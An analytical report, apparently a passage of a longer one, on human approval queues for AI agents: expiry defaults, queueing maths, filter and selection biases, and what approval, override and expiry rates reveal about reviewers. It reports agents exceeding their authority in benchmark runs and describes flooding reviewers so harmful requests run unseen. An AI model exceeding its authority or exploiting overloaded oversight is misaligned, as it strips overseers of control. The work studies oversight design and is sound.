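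| Escalate | A second reviewer spends time on it | The second reviewer may stop it |

The usual advice is to block an agent's operation when nobody answers the approval request in time. AWS recommends a safe fallback, which it says typically means blocking. In Step Functions, its workflow service, developers can set a time limit on the approval step, after which the workflow can notify other reviewers, pass the request to management or block the operation. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, also lists refusal by default as an option when operators cannot keep up.

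But blocking can do harm when the requested action would prevent damage. If an agent asks to undo a faulty software update and nobody answers, the fault continues to affect customers. Blocking can also add to the operator's load if the agent asks again. Suppose 15 new requests arrive every hour, waiting limits are random and average 10 minutes, and the agent repeats every expired request at a random later time until it gets an answer. The operator would then receive about 21 requests an hour, six of them repeats.

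Letting expired requests proceed keeps work moving. The passive drug warnings in the Seoul study also let physicians keep working, but the patient was at risk if the physician missed a relevant one.

When harm is rare, letting expired requests proceed by default can waste less time overall than blocking them. If 1 expired request in 1,000 is harmful and blocking a harmless one wastes 5 minutes, blocking is worthwhile only if a harmful request does more than about 5,000 minutes, or 83 hours, of damage. Deleting a customer database could easily do more damage than that, and part of it would fall on customers who had no say in the default.

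This default also gives attackers a reason to fill the queue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* mentions attacks that exhaust human reviewers with a flood of requests. At 30 requests an hour under first come, first served, a harmful request would have a 41% chance of running unseen. Blocking by default would stop that request, though the flood would still hold up legitimate work.

Keeping the request open prevents it from being decided by default, but the queue may grow without limit. *SARC* models this with a formula in which requests never expire. If an operator can handle 20 requests an hour, the average wait before handling is 3 minutes when 10 arrive each hour, 27 minutes when 18 arrive and 57 minutes when 19 arrive. When 30 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by ten an hour, so after an eight-hour day 80 requests are waiting, which would take the operator another four hours to clear.

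If each agent stops until its request is answered, it can have only one request open at a time. The queue can then never be longer than the number of agents, though many of them may stand idle. For larger groups of agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load per person and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

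AWS advises against approval steps with no time limit or escalation path, because the agent may stall indefinitely if no reviewer is available. Developers can also create a time limit by accident. AWS warns that one of its services will end an agent's session after 15 minutes if waiting for approval prevents the agent from answering routine health checks. An agent meant to wait overnight would then stop before anyone had made a decision.

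Escalation moves expired requests to a second reviewer. In the example with 30 requests an hour, that reviewer would receive about 12 an hour. If they worked as fast as the first operator and each request had a new time limit averaging 10 minutes, about 16% of those would expire again, so nobody would answer roughly 6% of the original requests. The real share would probably be higher, because requests expire in clusters when the first operator is overwhelmed and would reach the second reviewer in the same clusters. The second reviewer may also know less about the task and need longer for each decision.

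## Which cases reach the queue, and which never do?

The calculations above cover only requests that enter the queue, and earlier filters have usually removed many other events by then. A detector flags only what crosses its threshold, and software may suppress repeats. Users grant standing permissions, automated reviewers settle cases without a person, and an agent may decide not to ask. Each filter changes the mix of items in the queue, and so changes every rate calculated from it, even if the operator works as before.

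### How a filter changes the approval rate

Suppose a reviewer rejects every harmful request and, by mistake, 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, 10 are harmful. The reviewer rejects those 10 and about 20 of the 990 harmless requests, so the approval rate is 97.0%. The company then installs a filter that automatically approves 900 of the harmless requests. The reviewer now receives 100 requests, rejects the 10 harmful ones and about two of the 90 harmless ones, and approves 88.2%. A manager who watched only the approval rate would think the reviewer had become stricter.

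The table adds a less careful reviewer, who catches only half of the harmful requests, and a filter that blocks harmful requests instead.

| Queue | Approval rate, reviewer who catches all harmful requests | Approval rate, reviewer who catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful, 990 harmless | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| After a filter approves 900 harmless requests | 88.2% | 93.2% |
| After a filter blocks 9 harmful requests | 97.9% | 98.0% |

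In the unfiltered queue, the two reviewers' approval rates differ by only half a percentage point. Removing harmless requests widens the gap to five points, which makes the approval rate more informative, while removing harmful requests nearly eliminates the gap.

Automated filters can also change a reviewer's catch rate, because they tend to block the most obvious harmful requests. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of obvious harmful requests and 30% of subtle ones. If the queue contains equal numbers of each, the reviewer catches 60% overall. If a filter then blocks all the obvious ones, the catch rate drops to 30%, even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

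### Thresholds, repeats and automated reviewers

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode shows how much a stricter or looser filter can change a queue. Its slower second stage re-examines only what the first stage flags. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

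Suppose 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage would then flag about 860 actions, of which nine would be dangerous, a precision of 1.1%. Both stages together would flag about 48, of which eight would be dangerous, a precision of 17%. Reviewers would much prefer the shorter queue, but it would leave out one more dangerous action.

Few of these actions reach a person. Auto mode allows file searches and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The remaining prompts come from unusual situations, so their approval rate would not be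 comparable with the 97% reported for permission prompts.

Suppressing repeated alerts has a similar effect. Suppose doctors receive equal numbers of new and repeated reminders, and accept 30% of the new ones and 10% of the repeats, or 20% overall. If the hospital stops showing repeats, the overall acceptance rate rises to 30% even if doctors respond to new reminders exactly as before. To tell whether alert fatigue fell, the hospital would need to compare acceptance of new reminders before and after the change.

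### Standing permissions

A standing permission allows future actions of a given type without another prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a general-purpose program such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad, since a Python script can delete files as easily as a shell command can. The report does not specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

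Other settings remove even more prompts. Anthropic says that 62% of users have used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. A user who reads one request carefully and then clicks "don't ask again" may run hundreds of similar commands with only one approval in the log.

The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that still appear under these settings. Users probably silence prompts for commands they always approve, and those who would approve anything may turn prompts off. Both remove approvals from the data, so the rate would probably be higher if Claude Code showed a prompt for every action. Rules that forbid a command raise the measured rate, because they remove requests that the user would have rejected.

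The missing prompts are not a random sample either. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's article on an Anthropic usage study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that users grant more autonomy with experience. It also reports that on Anthropic's public API, 87% of the agent's actions in simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% in complex ones. Data on answered prompts will therefore overrepresent beginners and easy work.

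### When the agent decides whether to ask

Some prompts appear because a fixed rule requires them, while others appear only if the agent chooses to check with the user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how ten AI models make that choice in 156 short scenarios. Each scenario gives an instruction and a proposed action, and the model must act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleaned out of a folder. The proposed action moves an image to the trash in one version and deletes it permanently in the other.

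Three computer science students labelled the same scenarios. In scenarios where most of them would not have acted, the models acted 20% to 59% of the time, depending on the model. The students all agreed on only about half of the scenarios, so their labels are a rough standard. Even so, the range shows that a company could switch models and receive far fewer requests for the same work.

Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often than when it had only judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the drop may be because these tasks did not show the proposed action, so a model could have chosen a different one that needed no permission. Even so, the result is a reason not to estimate queue length by asking a model when it would check with the user.

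The agent's choice of when to ask also affects which kinds of action appear in the queue. When Pochampally made an action irreversible, the share of trials in which models acted without asking fell by 17 to 63 percentage points. Letting other people see the result made almost no difference. So an operator who receives few requests about public posts can't assume the agent rarely makes them. These results come from only a few families of scenarios, so they may not hold for other tasks.

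Instructions about when to ask can matter as much as the choice of model. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave agents data-science tasks with an important detail missing. Under a policy that discouraged unnecessary questions, GPT-5.4 never asked which measure of success to use, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of the tasks that left it out. Under a more permissive policy, agents asked about more of the ambiguous tasks but also asked needless questions about complete ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on how many of their questions are relevant and how many real obstacles they ask about. No model it tested did consistently well on both.

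The questions that reach a user may not be the most useful. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often left some requirements unsaid. This happened mostly in tasks that involved finding information, yet only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of those cases. Of the 609 questions from all models, 53% concerned something the user had already stated and 24% something the user had left out.

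Pochampally also summarises AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, less often when they had asked the user first. Someone who studied only the agents' requests would miss many of these actions.

### An experiment with user-written rules

A filter can also change which people answer a given request. This complicates Yan's experiment, which compared three ways of supervising the same simulated assistant. The 34 people described earlier decided on all 18 actions. Another 44 decided only on the ten that an automated reviewer sent them, which included all seven that went beyond the user's request. The remaining 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

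The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They averaged 10.9 prompts each, against 18 for people who decided everything. But they blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything and 54% in the group with the automated reviewer. Of their 245 unrequested actions (seven for each of 35 people), 31 matched a "never" rule, 15 ran under an "allow" rule and 199 led to a prompt. They approved 133 of those prompts (66.8%). The other two groups approved 40.3% and 46.1%.

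Selection could explain some of this difference. A person who writes "never" for private data will not see requests to read private messages, so only people who have not ruled this out see them. Comparing approvals for the same seven actions does not remove this problem, because different people answer the prompts.

Selection can explain at most part of the rule writers' higher approval rate. If they had refused all 46 actions for which they received no prompt, including the 15 they had allowed in advance, their approval rate would have been 133 out of 245 (54.3%), still higher than in either of the other groups. The last column of the table makes the same assumption for each action.

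| Unrequested action | Decided everything | Automated reviewer | Rule writers who received a prompt | All rule writers, if the rest had refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% | 89% |
| Buy travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% | 54% |
| Delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% | 49% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% | 43% |
| Post about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% | 43% |
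| Buy a lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% | 49% |

The rule writers remain highest on every row, though on some rows their lead is so small that one or two people could reverse it. Their approval rate was 26.5 points higher than that of people who decided everything, and this kind of selection can account for at most 12.5 of those points.

The final outcomes are better evidence because they also include actions that never led to a prompt. After adjustment, the rule writers blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided everything, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 32 points. The difference from the group with the automated reviewer was less certain. Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited more only for the rule-writing group. Excluding the later recruits made the difference slightly larger, so they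 did not cause it.

It is unclear why the rule writers approved more. They may have felt that the system was already protecting them because they had written rules. A smaller share of harmful items probably doesn't explain it, since about half of the rule writers' prompts concerned unrequested actions, compared with 39% for people who decided everything. The low-prevalence effect should therefore have made the rule writers stricter. Decisions in the study had no real consequences and covered only one simulated day, and people might write firmer rules after living with the prompts for a month.

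### Requests with no recorded outcome

Even when a request reaches an operator, the records often lack the information needed to judge the decision. If an operator approves a command that deletes a database, the damage soon becomes obvious, but a rejected command never runs, so nobody may find out whether it would have done harm.

Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example is a judge who decides whether to release a defendant on bail. The records show whether a released defendant returned to court, but not whether a detained one would have. Released defendants are also not a random sample, so a researcher can't simply apply their record to detained defendants. In other settings, the more cautious decision reveals the outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child-maltreatment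 hotline, where the outcome becomes known only if a worker takes up the call.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, which they call contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the people a lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. A predictive model then selects the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The model did better than the stricter judge if a smaller share of the people it would still release failed to return to court. A company could do something similar with several reviewers if it gives them comparable requests and some of them approve much more than others.

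Statistical corrections are harder when the person deciding knows things that the records omit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that judges may use such information, and derives a range of possible answers for that situation instead of a single figure. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) also estimates such ranges.

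Expired requests allow a simple version of the calculation. Suppose 40% of 1,000 requests expire, and a later check shows that 5% of the 600 answered ones were harmful. That makes 30 known harmful requests. If none of the 400 expired requests was harmful, the harmful share of the whole is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. If all of them were, it is 430 out of 1,000, or 43%. In general, if a share *e* of requests expires and a share *h* of the answered ones is harmful, the overall share lies between

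(1 − *e*) × *h* and (1 − *e*) × *h* + *e*.

The range is always as wide as the share of requests that expired, however many requests the company receives. Expired requests can distort the operator's apparent performance even more. If the operator rejected 24 of the 30 harmful requests that the operator reviewed, the catch rate is 80%. But the share of all harmful requests that the operator stopped could be anywhere from 5.6% to 80%, depending on how many of the expired ones were harmful.

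Assumptions can narrow the range. For example, if expired requests are at most twice as likely to be harmful as answered ones, the overall share is at most 7%. Checking some of the expired requests is safer than relying on an assumption. If an expert examines 100 of them at random and finds eight harmful, the best estimate of the overall share is 6.2%, and allowing for sampling error, it is probably between about 4.6% and 9%. This would reduce the range from 40 points to fewer than five.

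### Harm that raised no alert

Any attempt to measure the detector itself runs into the same difficulty, because investigators usually look into only the events it flags and so rarely discover what it missed. In medicine this is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes proposed a widely used correction for it in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which doctors scan 500 people for cancer and 100 have abnormal scans. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people with biopsies, the scan therefore seems to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

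The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy resemble those who did not. Two thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, which suggests 50 among all 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or only 57%.

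Researchers have often overlooked this bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 medical studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them.

Anthropic's estimate that a classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions may have a similar problem. It comes from 52 actions that an employee had denied or that someone had flagged afterwards. The test could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and if those are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than 17%. With only 52 cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

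The only direct way to learn about events that raised no alert is to examine a sample of them, but when harm is rare, the sample must be large. The detector described at the start of the report let 94,910 events pass, five of which were harmful. Someone who checked 1,000 of the passed events at random would have about a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones. That result would also be consistent with the detector having missed nearly 300 harmful events, in which case it would have caught only about a quarter of them. To show with reasonable confidence that the detector missed no more than ten, the checker would need to examine about 28,000 events without finding a harmful one. At one minute each, this would take more than 450 hours.

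Small samples also make the medical correction unstable. In the cancer example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 people with normal scans would raise the corrected figure from 57% to 77%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers discuss a real study of 435 women that reported a corrected figure of 100% for a cervical cancer test. They calculate that one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

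Checking more of the events that scored just below the detector's threshold would find missed harm faster. The analyst must then give those events less weight when estimating how much harm was missed, because they are overrepresented in the sample. Some checks should still go to events with very low scores, because types of harm that the detector does not recognise at all will be there.

### Comparing only flagged sessions

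Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode in real use shows how selection can affect a headline result. In May and June 2026, the company took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to data analysis. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity. Harm at that level that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

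These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have flagged sessions in the two modes at different rates. For example, they might flag a session because the agent attempted something dangerous, even if the classifier blocked the attempt. Auto mode would then have more flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened. The invented numbers below reproduce both of Anthropic's percentages even though the two modes are equally safe.

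| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 190 | 500 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 12 | 12 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful share of all sessions, if every harmful one was flagged | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The bias could instead make auto mode look less safe than it is. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions half as often as manual ones, auto mode would be about five times as safe by this measure, rather than the 2.6 times implied by the percentages. Anthropic's article gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth or how much of the gap could be chance.

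The people in the two groups may also have differed. Auto mode was not yet the default, so most of its users had probably chosen it, perhaps because their projects were less sensitive. The company could address this by randomly assigning the mode to users who agree to take part. It would then need to grade a random sample of the unflagged sessions along with the flagged ones, to estimate how much harm its safety systems missed in each group.

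## What do response and expiry rates say about an operator's diligence?

Even with no filter in front of the queue, careful and careless operators can have the same approval, response and expiry rates. Anyone judging diligence from these rates has to consider what else could have produced them.

### Approval rates

Write *b* for the harmful share of the answered requests, *a* for the share of harmless requests that the operator approves, and *c* for the catch rate. The approval rate is then

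*A* = (1 − *b*)*a* + *b*(1 − *c*).

The first term covers approved harmless requests, and the second covers approved harmful ones. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the operator approves 98% of the harmless ones. An operator who catches every harmful request approves 97.0% of all requests, and one who catches none approves 98.0%. The gap is only one percentage point because the formula multiplies *c* by *b*, which is 0.01 here.

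Chance can easily hide a gap that small. By the usual statistical standards, telling these two operators apart would take about 3,800 decisions from each. More data would not help if their values of *a* also differed. For example, if an operator approves 97.5% of requests and 1% of all requests are harmful, the catch rate is zero if *a* is 97.5% and 100% if *a* is 98.5%. Few organisations could measure *a* that precisely.

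The approval rate becomes more useful as harmful requests become more common:

| Harmful share of requests | Approval rate if the operator catches all of them | Approval rate if the operator catches none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 88.2% | 98.2% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 98.8% |

With a separate estimate of *b*, the approval rate also sets an upper limit on the catch rate. The harmful requests that an operator rejects cannot outnumber all the requests that the operator rejects, so

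*c* ≤ (1 − *A*) / *b*.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. If one prompt in ten were harmful, users could have rejected at most 70% of the harmful prompts at the March rate and 30% at the August rate. If one in a hundred were harmful, neither approval rate would limit the share they could have caught, because they rejected more prompts than were harmful.

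### Good and bad overrides

Override rates have a similar weakness. For most of the studies in their review, Poly and colleagues list the share of alerts that doctors overrode and the share of those overrides that reviewers judged appropriate. Doctors overrode about 60% of drug-interaction alerts in both a 2013 study by Slight and colleagues and a 2014 study by Nanji and colleagues, but reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 12% in the second.

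A higher override rate can accompany better decisions. Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function, and that 12% of those overrides were appropriate. In an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues (2018), doctors overrode 97% of such alerts, and 87.5% of the overrides were appropriate. Each study used its own criteria for an appropriate override, so some of the difference in appropriateness may come from the reviewers rather than the doctors.

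Reviewers may also have been too generous. Doctors often gave "will monitor" as their reason for an override, and reviewers could accept this if monitoring was a suitable precaution. Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed that the doctors then monitored the patient.

Wong and colleagues counted 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Suppose two hospital units both override 95% of their alerts, but 90% of the overrides are appropriate in one unit and 40% in the other. At those rates, the first unit would have about 4 actual or potential injuries per 100 overrides and the second about 11. This calculation assumes that inappropriate overrides cause the additional injuries, but patients whose doctors overrode alerts inappropriately may also have been sicker.

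Xie and colleagues advise managers to consider the override rate alongside other information, including how many alerts each role receives, how many need action, why staff override them and what happens to patients afterwards.

### Six explanations for an expired request

A manager can learn even less from an expiry than from an approval, because the operator has left no decision to examine. Neglect is only one of at least six possible causes.

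| Cause | What happened | What the records might show |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Requests arrived faster than the operator could answer them | The operator was answering other requests of similar importance throughout |
| Waiting limit | The time limit was too short for the task | Many answers came just before the limit, and a longer limit reduces expiries |
| Absence | The operator was asleep, in a meeting or off shift | Long runs of expiries with no other activity |
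| Routing | The request went to the wrong person, or to several people who each left it to the others | Expiries concentrated among certain recipients or types of request |
| Deliberate silence | The operator read the request and was content with the default | The operator opened the request but did not answer it |
| Neglect | The operator had the time and the information but did not look | Expiries during quiet periods when the operator was present |

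Operators are likely to let requests expire on purpose when the system blocks expired requests and prompts for a written reason with every rejection. Expiry is then the easiest way to refuse a request, and a manager who counts expiries as neglect will rate the operator lower for refusing.

To separate these causes, a log must record when the request appeared on the operator's screen, whether the operator opened it, and what else the operator was doing at the time. Without those details, an expiry caused by a badly addressed request looks the same as one caused by laziness.

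### Alerts that nobody opened

A lack of response to an alert can be misleading, as Singh, Thomas and colleagues show in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009). They followed 1,196 alerts about seriously abnormal scans and X-rays at a veterans' hospital in Houston and its satellite clinics. Each alert stayed in the clinician's alert window for two weeks unless someone opened it. Nobody opened 217 of them (18%).

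A reviewer who did not know which alerts had been opened then checked the patients' records for any action within four weeks, such as a further test or a call to the patient. If the records showed none, the researchers usually telephoned the clinician. Timely follow-up was missing for 9.7% of the unopened alerts and 7.3% of the opened ones, a difference that chance could explain. The true rate for unopened alerts could be anywhere from about 2 points lower to 7 points higher than the rate for opened ones.

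If a manager at this hospital had used unopened alerts to find neglected patients, 196 of the 217 alerts would have been for patients who had received timely follow-up. The manager would also have missed 71 of the 92 patients without timely follow-up, because someone had opened their alerts. In 62 of the 92 cases, the scan had raised suspicion of a new cancer, and 11 patients later received a new cancer diagnosis.

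Some alerts go unanswered because the operator is absent. Trainee doctors left 49% of their alerts unopened, compared with 14% for fully qualified physicians, but trainees worked in these clinics for only half a day to a day every two weeks. Singh and colleagues found a documented response to 74 of the alerts that trainees had not opened. For 34 of these, the trainee had acted on the result without opening the alert, and for the other 40, a colleague had dealt with it.

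Routing was another cause. When a trainee or specialist ordered the scan, the software also alerted the patient's regular doctor. Alerts sent to two clinicians went unopened 24% of the time, compared with 12% for alerts sent to one, even though only one of the two had to open them. The odds of missed follow-up were also about twice as high with two recipients, after adjustment for other factors. Singh and colleagues suspect that each clinician thought the other would handle it, and seven of the clinicians they telephoned volunteered that follow-up was someone else's job.

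Some results also reached the clinic by another route:

| How the result reached clinicians | Alerts | Never opened | No timely follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 745 | 18% | 11.3% |
| Alert, and the radiologist spoke to a clinician | 206 | 17% | 1.5% |
| Alert, and the patient was later admitted to hospital | 172 | 20% | 2.9% |
| All three | 73 | 19% | 0% |

The share of unopened alerts was nearly the same in every group, but the share without follow-up fell from 11.3% to zero. Whether someone opened the alert was therefore almost useless for predicting what happened to the patient. Radiologists telephoned mainly about emergencies, so the lower shares without follow-up partly reflect the urgency of those cases.

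The study comes from one hospital system and is almost twenty years old, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. A similar check is possible wherever someone can examine unanswered items afterwards. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* describes an Australian emergency department where two senior physicians assessed how important each unacknowledged abnormal result was.

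### Response times and the requests that never got one

Response times seem more informative than a simple count, but analysts often calculate them only from answered requests. For example, an operator might receive eight requests, each with a waiting limit of 10 minutes. The operator answers four, the agent withdraws two because it no longer needs them, and two expire.

| Minutes waited | What happened | Requests waiting just before | Estimated share still unanswered |
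|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answered | 8 | 87.5% |
| 2 | Answered | 7 | 75% |
| 3 | Withdrawn | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | Answered | 5 | 60% |
| 5 | Withdrawn | 4 | 60% |
| 8 | Answered | 3 | 40% |
| 10 | Two expired | 2 | 40% |

The four answers took 3.75 minutes on average, with a median of 3 minutes. Both figures overstate the operator's speed because they leave out the requests that waited longest. They can also improve as the service gets worse. With a limit of 6 minutes instead of 10, the request answered after 8 minutes would have expired, and the average would drop to 2.3 minutes even though the operator had answered only three requests.

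The last column of the table uses a method that Kaplan and Meier published in 1958 for survival data. It keeps every request in the calculation for as long as it was waiting. If *nᵢ* requests are waiting just before time *tᵢ* and the operator answers *dᵢ* of them at that time, the estimated share still unanswered at time *t* is the product

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ* / *nᵢ*)

over all answer times up to *t*. After 4 minutes, for example, it is 7/8 × 6/7 × 4/5 = 60%. A withdrawal does not lower the estimate, but it reduces the number waiting, so each later answer counts for more. By this method, the median response time is 8 minutes instead of 3.

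Statisticians call the withdrawn and expired requests censored because we know only that an answer would have taken longer than the time each request waited. Dropping these requests from the analysis discards that information.

Withdrawal and an answer are also competing outcomes, because whichever comes first prevents the other. The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates that the operator would have answered 60% of requests within 10 minutes if the agent had withdrawn nothing. The operator actually answered four of the eight, or 50%, while 25% ended in withdrawal and 25% in expiry. Those three shares show what happened to the requests. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is better for comparing operators whose agents withdraw requests at different rates.

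The method assumes that the operator would have answered the withdrawn requests at the same pace as those that stayed. The table doesn't show whether this is true. The share answered within 10 minutes would have been 75% if the operator had been about to answer both withdrawn requests, and 50% if the operator would never have answered either.

The assumption fails when withdrawal depends on importance. Suppose one request in five is important, and an operator would answer 90% of important requests and 50% of routine ones within 10 minutes, or 58% overall. Now suppose colleagues settle every important request by telephone as soon as it arrives, much as the Houston radiologists did with emergencies. Only routine requests are left, so the estimate drops to 50% even though the operator works as before. If the agent instead immediately withdraws half of the routine requests, the estimate rises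 to 63%.

Drawing separate curves for important and routine requests removes this bias, provided someone recorded the importance before the outcome was known. Expiries are less of a problem for the Kaplan–Meier estimate if every request has the same time limit. They become a problem if urgent requests have shorter limits or the operator lets some requests expire on purpose.

### Comparing like with like

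Load alone can raise the expiry rate severalfold, as the queueing calculations showed, so comparing two operators' totals can be unfair. In this invented example, Ana works mostly in busy hours and Ben mostly in quiet ones:

| | Ana: requests | Ana: expired | Ben: requests | Ben: expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hours | 900 | 30% | 100 | 40% |
| Quiet hours | 100 | 2% | 900 | 5% |
| All hours | 1,000 | 27.2% | 1,000 | 8.5% |

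Ana's overall expiry rate is more than three times Ben's, but hers is lower when we compare hours with a similar load, whether busy or quiet. Differences in the type of request can also distort the overall rates, since an operator who receives the difficult ones will need more time for each.

Random assignment is better still, because it also balances unrecorded differences. If software randomly sends each request to one of two reviewers, any lasting gap between their approval rates must come from the reviewers or their working conditions. But the gap may not come from how they handle harmful requests. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the reviewers approve 97% and 94%. Differences in how many harmful requests they catch can explain at most one of the three percentage points between them, so the stricter reviewer must be rejecting more harmless requests, and may or may not be catching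 more harmful ones.

Certain patterns are better evidence about diligence than any overall rate. Suppose a request marked as important arrives at 10:00 and expires at 10:10, and the operator approves eight routine requests in that time. The operator was clearly present and had time to open at least one more item, so absence and workload are poor explanations. The screen may still have shown the important request at the bottom of the list, or the operator may have put it off because it looked difficult. If important requests keep expiring this way after someone has checked the display and the labels, neglect or poor prioritising becomes the most likely explanation.

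A pattern of slow responses to most alerts but fast responses to urgent ones is reassuring. The nurses in Philadelphia took about ten minutes to respond to most alarms but just over a minute for those signaling lethal heart rhythms, so their slow average was a poor guide to how they treated emergencies.

An expiry rate far above that expected for the load is also worth investigating. In the queueing model, about 5% of requests expired when an operator received 10 an hour and had a fixed limit of 10 minutes for each. If 40% expire instead, the operator may be away from the desk for much of the day, or the requests may take far longer to judge than assumed.

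### Supervising without approving

An operator can also supervise in ways that approval figures leave out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from the 20% mentioned earlier for new users to more than 40% for those with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

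With automatic approval, a user's queue log would show every request answered at once and none expired, even though nobody had made a decision. The interruptions suggest that some of these users were still watching. Anthropic interprets the change as a shift in how people supervise, from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the data are weak evidence for it. Interruptions would increase somewhat anyway, because a user who has turned off the prompts can no longer object by rejecting one. The Decoder plays down the increase, pointing out that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The two trends are also averages over groups of users, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who approve automatically.

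The experienced users were also an unusual group. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. They may have differed from casual users from the start.

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7% of cases, they had received enough help to carry on alone. These reasons account for more than half of interruptions, and none is obviously about safety. An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention at that moment, but not that they would have noticed a dangerous command.

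A fall in interventions is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so staff may have stepped in less because they had less to correct.

### What a response-rate target rewards

A manager who takes a high response rate as a sign of diligence may make it a target. The easiest way for an overloaded operator to meet that target is to approve some requests without reading them.

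The operator in the earlier example receives 30 requests an hour and can carefully review 20 of them, or 67%. If the manager demands a 90% response rate, the operator must answer 27 an hour. Approving a request without reading it takes 10 seconds, so the operator can meet the target by carefully reviewing 19.6 requests an hour and approving the other 7.4 unread. Those 7.4 approvals take just over a minute in total.

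The table shows the result for 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. It assumes that a careful review catches 80% of harmful requests, that clicking without reading catches none, and that harmful requests are spread evenly across the three groups.

| | No target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed carefully | 667 | 653 |
| Requests approved unread | 0 | 247 |
| Requests that expire | 333 | 100 |
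| Harmful actions that run, if expiry blocks | 1.3 | 3.8 |
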